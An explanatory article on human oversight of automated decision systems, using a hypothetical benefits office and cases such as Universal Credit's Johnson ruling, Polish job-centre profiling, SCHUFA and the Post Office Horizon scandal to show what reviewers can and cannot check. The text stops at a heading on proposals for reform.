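# Human oversight of algorithmic decisions: checking a system's choice without understanding how it works

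## What is being checked, and why the reviewer cannot look inside

Human oversight of algorithmic decisions means having a person check what a computer system has decided or recommended, with the power to reject it. Benefits agencies, banks, hospitals and police forces all use some version of it. The reviewer usually cannot follow how the system reached its answer, and often has little time to agree or object. Researchers have examined what reviewers can still check, and how reliably, since the early studies of industrial automation, and data-protection authorities now consider the question too.

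An automated decision system is software that produces a decision, score or recommendation about a case. It may apply rules that a person wrote or a model that a computer fitted to past cases. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, covers both kinds. The system's result for a case is its output. The reviewer is the person who checks outputs, and an override is the reviewer's replacement of an output with another decision.

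A hypothetical benefits office uses a system that issues 10,000 yes-or-no decisions a month. About 200 are wrong, either refusing the benefit to someone entitled to it or granting it to someone who isn't. This estimate comes from an audit in which specialists reopened a random sample of old files and decided each case again from the evidence, so the office doesn't know which of the new decisions are wrong. An official must sign all 10,000, and the wrong ones arrive in the same layout as the right ones, without a warning. An official who did nothing else for a 160-hour month would have about 58 seconds for each.

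### Secrecy, complexity and lack of time

Several obstacles can keep the official from seeing how the system works, and they have different cures.

The simplest reason a reviewer cannot look inside a system is secrecy. Somebody understands the system, or could, but the owner will not show it. A supplier may be guarding a trade secret, or an agency may fear that claimants would game a published fraud rule. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students ended up below their teachers' predictions. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but, according to the EDPS, was met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Its statisticians would have been able to understand the algorithm if Ofqual had disclosed it.

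Disclosure helps much less when the obstacle is technical complexity. A learned model may consist of millions of numerical weights, and a printout of them would not help an official understand it. Written rules are often not transparent to the person at the desk either. Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, runs on written regulations that anyone can read. By September 2018 its computer system had cost £1.3 billion to build, with an estimated £1 billion still to spend. In the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), Lady Justice Rose thought that programming it must be an exercise of "mind-boggling complexity". The government's own barrister warned the judges that a sensible-looking correction might contain a hidden defect that neither he nor the officials instructing him could immediately identify. The two kinds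 of software still differ in a way that matters to a specialist, though not to a caseworker with 58 seconds. Given enough time, a specialist can trace one award through the rules and give a reason for each step, whereas a trace through a learned model is only a very long calculation.

The remaining obstacle is a lack of time or training. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much support each person would get. Advisers had the authority to change it, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Publishing the formula would have done little to solve these problems.

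In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist writing about industrial automation, made an argument that goes beyond these obstacles. An organisation installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to monitor it. The operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task", she wrote, in a passage that the EDPS quotes. Her argument is strongest when the process cannot be paused for checking. An official can take a day over a benefit claim, and some answers are much easier to check than to produce, so "impossible" seems too strong for office work. But her description fits the official's position well, because the official also judges from outside whether a decision is acceptable, though it does not specify what makes a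 decision acceptable.

### Three meanings of "correct"

A decision can be correct in three senses. The software may have applied its rule properly to the true facts of the case, the rule may follow the law or the legislature's purpose in making that law, or the decision may turn out well. Decisions meet one of these standards but fail another more often than one might expect, so a reviewer who has confirmed one has not confirmed the others.

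The *Johnson* case shows the difference between calculating faithfully and applying a lawful rule. Danielle Johnson was a school dinner lady who earned £472 a month, paid on the last working day. Universal Credit calculates each award over a monthly "assessment period" that starts from the date of the claim. Johnson claimed on 31 August 2017, so her periods ran from the last day of one month to the last day but one of the next. In 2018, 31 March was Easter Saturday, so the school paid March wages on Thursday 29 March. The period from 28 February to 30 March therefore included two wage payments, and the next period included none.

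This does not even out over time, because the deduction is not a flat percentage of earnings. In 2018, a parent in Johnson's position could earn £192 a month, the "work allowance", before the benefit was reduced. Each pound earned above that reduced the benefit by 63p.

| Two consecutive periods | Earnings counted | Deduction from benefit |
|---|---|---|
| One wage in each | £472, then £472 | £176.40 + £176.40 = £352.80 |
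| Both wages in the same period | £944, then £0 | £473.76 + £0 = £473.76 |

In the second row, she loses £120.96 more for the same work and pay, because she has no wages in the empty period for the allowance to protect. With her pay dates, this happened four times in 2018, for a total loss of about £484, close to the £500 a year she described to the court. *Fatally upsetting the computer*, a legal commentary on the case by Meers, puts four such shifts at £1,168, using the April 2020 allowance. That figure is the sum of the allowances, but the benefit lost is 63% of it, about £736.

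A lower court had found the calculation wrong, reading into the regulation a duty to adjust for wages that belonged to another period. The Court of Appeal disagreed and found that the software had followed its rule. Under regulation 54 the calculation is to be "based on the actual amounts received in that period", and Parliament had meant a computer to be able to carry it out without an official deciding which month each payment belonged to. The judges then held that the government's refusal to write an exception into the rule was irrational, in the demanding legal sense that no reasonable minister would have struck that balance. The Department for Work and Pensions had conceded that the effect was arbitrary. It argued that a mass system needs clear, fixed rules, that a rebuilt calculator would cost at least £7.35 million, and that correcting a single claimant by hand took about an hour and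 a half. With possibly 85,000 people affected, one round of manual corrections would take about 127,500 hours, so the objection had some substance. The defence seems to have failed because the calendar makes the problem predictable years ahead and the regulations already contained exceptions for other groups. On 20 October 2020 the department laid new regulations that let it move a wage to another assessment period.

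An official who recalculated Johnson's award for March 2018 would have confirmed it to the penny. Comparing it with the neighbouring months would have been more useful, since her benefit swung between roughly £480 and more than £900 while nothing in her life had changed. In 2012, a minister worried that claimants would manipulate their pay, and officials told him they were working on thresholds to prompt an investigation of large fluctuations. The final scheme did not include these thresholds.

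The remaining sense, a decision that turns out well, is looser still. A bank may correctly apply a lawful and sensible lending rule, and the borrower may still lose his job a month later and default. A clerk's arithmetic mistake may give a family the £300 that prevents an eviction. These outcomes don't change whether the decisions were sound. Thousands of outcomes provide some evidence about a rule, but one outcome provides very little about a single case. In the benefits office, a decision is "wrong" if the law, applied to the true facts, required the opposite answer, regardless of how the claimant fared afterwards.

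### When the right answer becomes known

Ground truth is the correct answer for a case, if one exists and someone can find it. Much of what a reviewer can do depends on when that answer becomes available.

A reviewer can sometimes find out at once whether a system's decision was correct, for example by using a birth certificate to check that a claimant was over 18 on the date of the claim, or a calculator to check that a column of figures adds up. More often the answer comes late. A bank learns over several years whether a five-year loan was a good one, and by then it may have replaced the system that approved the loan.

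In other cases the outcome is known for only some decisions, and the decision itself determines which. A refused borrower never shows whether he would have repaid. Suppose that a bank's system considers 1,000 applicants, accepts 700 and refuses 300, and that 630 of the 700 repay. The bank knows that 70 acceptances were mistakes, but not how many refusals were. The system was right in 630 of the 1,000 cases if all 300 would have repaid, and in 930 if all would have defaulted, so its accuracy is somewhere between 63% and 93%. The existing records cannot narrow that range. The bank would have to lend to some of the people whom its system rejects, or find out how they fared with other lenders, which is informative but doesn't show exactly how they would have fared with this bank.

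The benefits office's record of errors is lopsided in a similar way. Some claimants who are wrongly refused will appeal and win, which exposes those errors, but hardly anyone appeals against money they should not have received. A file of successful appeals therefore contains one type of error, wrongful refusals, and over-represents claimants who had the stamina or advice to object. The audit avoids this bias because it draws cases at random, whether or not anyone complained.

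For other decisions, ground truth never becomes available. If social workers take a child into care, nobody will learn what would have happened at home. There may be no fact at all about the merit of a grant application, only the judgements of competent people, who disagree.

### What 98% accuracy leaves open

Validating a system means comparing many of its outputs with ground truth and counting how often they agree. To validate a single output, the reviewer has to establish that the claimant should get that answer on the evidence in the file. The benefits system does well on the first test, with 9,800 right decisions out of 10,000, or 98%. That is perhaps a reason to use it, and it is a reason to expect the next decision to be right, but it gives the official no way to tell whether that decision is among the 2% that are wrong.

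The audit's overall accuracy figure doesn't help the official choose which decisions to reject. If she responds to the audit by rejecting 200 decisions a month at random, about 2% of those will be wrong, so she will correct about 4 errors and overturn about 196 correct decisions. The month's errors will rise from 200 to about 392. Signing everything would leave fewer errors, but her review would then add nothing. To improve on the system, she needs information that differs between the right decisions and the wrong ones, and an overall accuracy figure is the same for all of them.

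The accuracy figure can also hide the kinds of errors a program makes. If 200 of the 10,000 applicants were ineligible for the benefit, a program that approved everyone would be 98% accurate but detect none of those 200.

Breaking the accuracy down by type of case helps somewhat. Suppose 9,000 of the claims are straightforward and contain 45 errors, while 1,000 involve irregular earnings and contain 155. The error rates are then 0.5% and 15.5%, and the official knows where to spend her time. But 845 of the 1,000 irregular claims were decided correctly, and she still has to look at evidence to find the 155 that were not.

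All such figures come from cases that have already been tested. A learned model can still make a confident error on an unfamiliar kind of case, and its good record is part of the reason the error is hard to catch. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a paper on medical systems, describes how a usually reliable model might confidently predict a low risk of malignancy for a patient unlike those in its training data, and how a busy clinician might then stop considering alternatives.

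### Following too readily, and refusing too readily

The clinician in that example shows automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet* in a discussion of automated hiring advice, described it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguished commission errors from omission errors. A commission error is following a wrong output, as when an official refuses a claimant because the system reports that she earns too much, although the payslip in her file shows that she does not. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not raise it, as when an official accepts a forged tenancy agreement that the system did not flag. Participants in *Automation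 bias in electronic prescribing* made both kinds of error, overlooking mistakes when the software gave no alert and acting on false alerts.

The definition of the bias requires that a person accept the system's output "despite contrary evidence", so agreement alone does not show it. An official who accepts 98% of the outputs of a system that is right 98% of the time may be doing her job perfectly, or she may not be reading the files.

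It is less clear whether the bias is specific to machines. A NASA report, *Automation*, compared people's performance on identical events with and without an automated aid, and concluded that omission errors came from having the aid and not from a general tendency to complacency. (The aid also improved performance modestly when it was not in error.) That comparison cannot show whether a human adviser would have had the same effect. Barot's (2024) review for the French data-protection authority, *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which doctors received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a person, although people had written all of it. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when it carried the algorithm label, but the quality of their diagnoses followed the quality of the advice under either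 label. Some apparent deference to computers may therefore be deference to any answer people see before forming their own.

The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice because it comes from an algorithm. Barot describes forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which participants who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to switch to a human forecaster, even when the human made up to twice as many mistakes. People seem to forgive a colleague's error more easily than a program's. Barot adds that the aversion does not appear for purely deterministic tasks such as logical calculation, where people already expect a computer to do better than they would.

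Aversion causes many errors when a system is as accurate as the one in the benefits office. That system makes 49 right decisions for every wrong one, so an official who overturns just one in 49 of the right decisions creates 200 new errors a month, as many as the system made by itself. Automation bias still gets most of the attention in public discussion, and aversion can sound like healthy scepticism.

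## Choose between advice, automatic decision with a veto, and full automation

The official has 58 seconds per file because the benefits office wants her signature on all 10,000 decisions. The office could divide the work differently. The system could collect payslips and add up earnings, and leave the decision to her. It could recommend an answer that takes effect once she approves it. It could decide subject to her veto, so that a refusal letter goes out on Friday unless she objects by then. Or it could decide alone, and an official would look at a case only if the claimant appealed.

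You can tell these modes apart by what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If she is ill for a week, claims pile up in an office where the system informs or recommends, but where the system decides, its decisions go out unchecked.

### Levels and stages of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at MIT, set out a scale of ten levels in a report on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Engineers still use it, usually in a slightly reworded form:

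| Level | What the computer does | Mode in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | None: the official works alone |
| 2–3 | Offers all the options, or a short list of them | Informs |
| 4–5 | Suggests one option, or carries it out if the person approves | Recommends |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Decides unless stopped |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person | Decides, with review afterwards |
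| 8–9 | Acts, and tells the person only on request or at its own discretion | Decides alone |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Decides alone |

The newer terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" fit on this scale, although writers use them loosely. A reviewer is in the loop if nothing takes effect until she acts, which covers the levels up to 5. She is on the loop if the system acts by itself while she watches and can interrupt. This covers level 6, and perhaps level 7 if she can undo an action before it does harm. Review on appeal is harder to place because it depends on the claimant noticing the mistake, whereas at level 7 the computer reports its actions to its operator.

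Giving a whole system one level of automation can mislead, because a decision involves several kinds of work. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens separated four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A benefits office might let software fetch wage records and calculate monthly earnings without supervision, have an official decide entitlement, and let the software make the payment.

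Having a person make the final decision protects less than it seems to if the system's analysis has already determined the result. In the *Johnson* case, an official given only the earnings totals for the two periods, £944 and £0, would have reached the same result as the computer by applying the rule herself. The EDPS notes that what users of decision-support systems see often reflects a series of analytical steps the system has already taken.

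### What the reviewer is there to do

The right mode depends on what the organisation wants from the reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aims and ranks them from least to most demanding. It is a framework by 20 researchers from fields including computer science, psychology and law. In handover, the reviewer takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the reviewer identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the reviewer and the system together do better than either would alone, so the reviewer has to reject wrong outputs and leave the right ones in place.

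Handover suits a large volume of routine cases, because the system can decide most of them alone and pass on the rest. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that transfers a case to an official when income records conflict with the income a claimant declared. But many systems have no mechanism for this, even if they register high uncertainty, and a system that registers high confidence in a wrong decision will not hand over the case. Handover is also harder when the person must act quickly. A driver cannot spend a morning working out why the system has handed over, as an official can with a claim. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. According to the EDPS, American accident investigators blamed her distraction but also noted that Uber's design did too little to ensure that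 she was supervising the car. People who rarely take over may also lose the skill to do it well.

To catch errors, a reviewer needs time between the system's output and its consequences, or a way to reverse them. This favors advice, or a veto with a long enough delay. Reversal may be only partial. The office can pay a wrongly refused claimant three months late, but it cannot undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. Gaube and colleagues add that success depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the reviewer can identify them, and whether her intervention works.

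Synergy requires the reviewer to contribute something the system lacks. An official who has spoken to a claimant, for example, may know that the job on his payslip ended last week. If she has only the same file as the system and judges it less accurately, her changes will on average make the decisions worse. *Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024) describes an experiment in which Jacobs and colleagues asked clinicians to choose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients. Clinicians with a machine's recommendation did about as well as those without one, and both groups did worse than the machine alone. The clinicians could not question the patients, however, which may have removed their main advantage. An office that hopes for synergy should first find out how accurate its officials are without the system and what they know that is missing from its data. If they have such knowledge, the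 system should either give them information or withhold its answer until they have formed their own.

### How advice becomes a decision

An office can choose the advice mode and still end up with decisions that are automatic in practice. The EDPS uses researcher Ben Wagner's term "quasi-automation" for cases where people formally decide but largely follow the system. Its example is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects as a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating.

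Automation bias may explain part of this, but working conditions can produce the same result without it. Suppose the official can approve a claim with one click but must spend ten minutes writing a note to disagree. At 58 seconds per file, each note takes as long as reviewing ten claims, so she will sensibly object only to glaring mistakes. If "approve" is already selected on the screen, a moment's inattention also counts as agreement. Barot adds that responsibility can discourage disagreement. When an organisation attributes a decision to the algorithm, a person is safe following it but may have to answer for the result if she departs from it.

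Production targets make this worse. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared tax records with the income welfare recipients reported, and discrepancies often led to a debt notice. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that management set targets for their volume and that many employees processed them without proper review. These employees had the power to override the system and, in the EDPS's view, enough understanding to do so.

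The most extreme figure for time per case comes from the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system that compares a patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures Cigna accepts for it. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account and described PxDx as a simple check on the billing codes of common, inexpensive procedures, made after the patient had received treatment. If so, full automation with a good appeal process might have been defensible. But nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, and if a few doctors did read some files properly, the other denials got even less time. The doctors' signatures therefore added very little to the software's decisions.

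#### Poland's one override in a hundred

Poland's profiling of unemployed people is one of the few cases with a published override rate. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas, describes a system that calculated a score from 24 pieces of data. Some came from an interview in which staff had to fit answers into fixed options, such as 22 for the main obstacle to a person's return to work. The system put about two thirds of unemployed people in the second of three profiles, which received the most resources. It put around 30% in the third, for people with serious difficulties, and job centres had little to offer them.

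The government initially intended the system as an advisory tool, but early statistics indicated that clerks overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases. They lacked time and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In an earlier article for HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, Niklas wrote that the rules also made it difficult to change a person's category.

A 1% override rate would have been about right if 99% of the profiles had been correct. But in the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Those answers suggest that staff did not believe 99% of the profiles were correct. It seems more likely that many clerks accepted profiles they had little faith in, or had no time to form a view. The 1% is also a national figure, and practice varied a lot between offices,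 some of which treated the profile as only one part of a broader assessment.

*How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish system in the *Journal of European Social Policy*, attributes the clerks' behaviour to policy, organisation, professional standards and technology, whereas earlier research focused on the limits of human attention. The cause affects the remedy, because a course on automation bias would not have given the clerks more time or protected them from their supervisors. The government decided to scrap the system by December 2019, after Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against its legal basis.

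#### Avola and the promise that a person decides

Dutch municipalities use a program called Avola to apply the rules on social assistance. Rotterdam's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, *Rights of Rotterdam residents*, describes how Avola produces a report that advises whether the applicant is entitled to benefits and explains how it applied the rules and which data were decisive. According to the entry, a professional always makes the decision and may depart from the advice. The Leiden region's entry, *Assess assistance application*, uses nearly the same wording and adds that a member of staff always checks the advice.

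Neither entry states how many times employees departed from Avola's advice or how long they have to check it, so a reader cannot tell whether Avola advises or decides in practice. Both municipalities acknowledge that wrong advice could lead an employee to refuse benefits, but they claim that only incorrect information could make the advice wrong. That claim is too strong, because a programmer can also misread the law. Danielle Johnson lost money even though the computer had her correct wages and applied its rule as programmed.

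de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied Avola in a Dutch city that they do not name. They read the city's internal assessment of the program's effect on fundamental rights. Where the form asked about error measurements, officials had answered that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached". The city did not track them. One participant, a legal adviser at a civil-society organisation, pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They might be short of time, and might have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff whenever they disagreed with Avola. The study did not measure whether this happened, so it remains a plausible concern. The city could settle it cheaply by publishing the override rate and the time per case.

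### When a score is itself a decision

*Case C-634/21 SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), addresses the difference between who formally makes a decision and what determines its outcome. The case arose from a dispute over a loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay, assuming that she will behave like other people with similar characteristics, and supplies this score to lenders.

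A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the CJEU identifies only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its business partners made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the legal question to the CJEU.

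That question depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the CJEU had never interpreted before, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. When such a decision is made, the person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank decided, SCHUFA would not owe OQ that information, and the bank could not supply it because it generally doesn't have it, so nobody could fulfil her right.

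The CJEU examined the three conditions for Article 22 to apply. It read the word "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. To assess the effect on the person, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". They concluded that the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. They reasoned that a narrower reading would let companies circumvent Article 22 by separating the calculation from the formal decision.

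The article prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, and noted that court's serious doubts.

The CJEU did not examine any bank's review procedure and relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding about refusals. Commentators sometimes read more into the judgment, as Barot does in writing that the CJEU found the bank employees' review not to be meaningful because they never contested the score. The CJEU also did not set a numerical threshold for "draws strongly". A bank that refuses 99% of applicants with low scores is clearly covered, but it is unclear whether one that refuses 60% is.

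The case also involved separate companies, so it does not directly settle how the law applies to an agency that runs its own system. For such an agency, EU guidelines similarly put substance over form. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes their warning that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement".

### The benefits office, mode by mode

The benefits office can compare its options by counting hours. Suppose an official needs 30 minutes to decide a claim from facts the system has assembled, and 12 minutes to check a recommendation against the file. Suppose also that 300 claimants appeal each month whichever option the office chooses. At 90 minutes per appeal, that adds 450 hours of work a month. A full-time official works 160 hours a month.

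| Mode | Review before the decision takes effect | With appeals | Full-time officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs; official decides every claim | 5,000 hours | 5,450 hours | 34.1 |
| Recommends; official checks every claim | 2,000 hours | 2,450 hours | 15.3 |
| Decides unless stopped; official checks the 1,000 irregular claims | 200 hours | 650 hours | 4.1 |
| Decides alone; review only on appeal | 0 hours | 450 hours | 2.8 |
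| Present practice: 58 seconds per claim | 160 hours | 610 hours | 3.8 |

Having officials decide every claim could take 5,000 hours and still produce more errors. If officials are wrong in 3% of claims, the month's errors rise from 200 to 300. This mode makes sense only for claims where officials have information that the system cannot get.

Checking every recommendation would use most of the officials' time on the claims with the fewest errors. The 9,000 straightforward claims would take 1,800 hours to check and contain 45 errors, so each correction would take 40 hours even if the officials caught them all. The 1,000 claims with irregular earnings would take 200 hours and contain 155 errors, or about 77 minutes per error. Mistaken overrides also matter more among the straightforward claims, because overturning 1 in 199 of the right decisions would cancel out the benefit of catching every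 error.

A veto over the irregular claims therefore looks much better than present practice, and takes only 40 more hours a month. But decisions take effect unless the official vetoes them, so if she is away for a week, about 250 irregular decisions go through unchecked, with nearly 40 errors among them. The office could instead require her approval for these claims, which would take the same 200 hours. A week's absence would then delay about 250 decisions. The delay would hurt people who need the money, but the office could see the backlog and bring in a colleague, whereas it would not notice the 40 errors.

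For the straightforward claims, the office should probably treat grants and refusals differently. If the law authorises it, the system could grant benefits automatically, because a delay would harm many entitled people to catch a few who are not. The office could hold refusals for five working days, during which an official can stop them. If she spends four minutes on each of 1,500 refusals a month, enough to compare the stated reason with the document behind it, the work takes another 100 hours. Most refusals will be right, but missing a wrong one may leave a family without income, while mistakenly overriding a right one costs the office money.

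The combined arrangement needs 300 hours of review and 450 of appeals, or about 4.7 officials compared with 3.8 now. It does not catch wrongful grants among the straightforward claims, and the people who receive them are unlikely to complain. The office can find these errors only through what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, looking for patterns across many cases and then correcting the system. To do this, it has to keep reopening a random sample of the files that no official saw.

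## Recognise errors that raise no alarm

The 200 wrong decisions a month in the benefits office are silent errors, which look like correct decisions and trigger no warning. Other faults are easy to notice, such as a program crash, a blank field or a claimant's age recorded as 190. The cause of a silent error can lie anywhere between the claimant's payslip and the official's screen, and its location determines what evidence would reveal it.

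### Where a silent error starts

| Where the error arises | Example in the benefits office | What the official sees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | An employer reports a wage of £1,400 instead of £140 | A correct refusal for someone who earns £1,400 |
| Wrong code | An employer corrects a wage report, and the program adds the new figure to the old one | A monthly total that many other claimants really do earn |
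| Wrong rule, correctly computed | The rule counts two wages in one month because of the calendar | An award that a recalculation confirms to the penny |
| Right model, wrong people | A model fitted to employees' claims scores a self-employed carpenter | A score in the usual range |
| Right result, wrongly displayed | The system grants the claim, but the screen shows the result of the previous file | A complete refusal, with a reason |

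A wrong input looks normal because the system processes it correctly at every later step. Many claimants do earn £1,400, and only the payslip shows that this one doesn't. Faulty code tends to go unnoticed because it rarely causes errors. Staff would notice within a week if a program added up every wage wrongly, so the faults left in a working system usually appear only after an unusual sequence of events.

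A wrong rule is harder to notice, because recalculating the answer with the same rule makes the answer look more reliable. A model applied to the wrong people also gives no sign of trouble, because it returns a score for any file with the right fields filled in. A faulty score looks ordinary if it falls within the normal range, as the faulty risk scores for child-welfare cases did in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

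Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions a bug in the computer systems of the courts service for England and Wales that lost or overwrote evidence, or made it seem lost. A judge looking at an empty folder could not tell which had happened. Auditing the database does not reveal a display fault, because the stored record is correct.

When errors are rare, it is also harder to notice that several have the same cause. Suppose that 40 of the office's 200 monthly errors come from one fault in the code. An official who checks 50 files a day will see about one error a day, but only about one a week from this fault. Even if she catches every one, she has little reason to connect this week's error with last week's.

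### Horizon and the missing cash

From 1999 the UK Post Office kept its branch accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, entered each transaction, and Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If the till held less, the Post Office treated the difference as a shortfall and generally expected the subpostmaster to pay it.

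One of Horizon's faults came to light in October 2015 at Dalmellington, in Scotland. A subpostmaster was recording a transfer of £8,000 in cash to a smaller outreach branch. The screen did not close when she confirmed the transfer, so she kept pressing the key, and Horizon recorded another £8,000 each time. The recorded total reached £32,000, which left the accounts £24,000 out. Each entry was a valid transaction with a time and her user name on it. Fujitsu later found more than a hundred similar events over the previous five years.

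As a human check, Post Office auditors visited branches and counted the cash, and they may well have counted it correctly. But they compared it with Horizon's figure, so an error in that figure looked like a loss at the branch. Subpostmasters could ring a helpline, but they had limited means of investigating a disputed transaction themselves, and many later recalled helpline staff telling them that nobody else had the problem.

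A system can be very accurate overall and still put many innocent people under suspicion. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts monthly, which makes 144,000 balances a year, and Horizon creates a false shortfall in 1 of every 1,000. Horizon would be right 99.9% of the time, and an average branch would meet the fault once in 83 years. There would still be 144 false shortfalls a year. If theft caused another 200, about 42% of the subpostmasters under suspicion would be innocent. The 99.9% is the accuracy across all balances, but an investigator sees only those that show a shortfall.

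The number of convictions might have been a warning. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, or roughly 55 a year, compared with 90 in the 11 years before, or about 8 a year. The comparison is rough because the firm also dates Horizon's introduction to 1996, earlier than other accounts do. Convictions would also have risen if a better accounting system had begun to expose thefts that paper records concealed. The Post Office needed to find out whether Horizon was exposing thefts or making errors, and it could not do that by counting the cash again.

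According to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, the public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, concluded in July 2025 that a number of senior people at the Post Office knew the original Horizon could make errors. Some employees also knew of bugs in the version that replaced it in 2010. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* puts the number of people imprisoned at about 236. Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 suicides were connected with Horizon. His first volume covers the harm people suffered and compensation, and a more substantial report is still to come, according to Computer Weekly's *Top 10 Post Office scandal stories of 2025*.

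Subpostmasters exposed the errors by joining together. Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales, helped to found a campaign group in 2009, and 555 subpostmasters eventually sued the Post Office together. In December 2019, 20 years after Horizon was introduced, the High Court found that bugs in the system could cause false shortfalls and had done so. An Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in May 2024.

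Compensation has been slow. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports figures from a parliamentary committee. Three schemes had paid about £1.44 billion by 31 January 2026, but 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer. A fixed-sum offer took 143 days on average, against a target of 30, and a fully assessed case took 450 days. Another 174 people had not answered official letters about their convictions, which a lawyer for claimants attributed to trauma and mistrust. Fujitsu had accepted a "moral obligation" to contribute but had paid nothing. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest and aim to send files to prosecutors in early 2028 if they can double their team.

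### The presumption that the computer was working

English law presumes that a computer was operating correctly at the relevant time unless there is evidence that it wasn't, so the Post Office did not have to prove in court that Horizon worked.

The law used to put the burden on the party relying on a computer-generated document. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept the document out of evidence unless that party could show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking it inaccurate because someone had misused the computer. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, the official adviser on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without a replacement, and the presumption has applied since 2000.

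*Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), published by IALS, a legal research institute in London, quotes the Law Commission as saying that courts would presume that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time". The Commission counted computers among these instruments, but the comparison is weak. A slow clock is usually slow all day, so testing it in the afternoon gives some evidence about the morning. Horizon, however, could record thousands of transfers correctly and then get one wrong when a screen failed to close.

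The presumption can be rebutted. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant shows that the software may not have worked correctly, the party relying on it must prove that it did. It was hard for a subpostmaster to show this because the Post Office or Fujitsu held the useful evidence, such as logs of known bugs and records of corrections and complaints from other branches. A defendant needed evidence of a fault to justify a search of the records where that evidence would be found. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* also notes that a defendant is unlikely to have the evidence without access to the system.

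Pleading guilty could therefore look sensible even to someone who had taken nothing. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a charge of theft. After a plea like hers, no court examined the Horizon software, and the conviction added to the number of cases in which nobody had shown it to be wrong.

#### Proposals for reform

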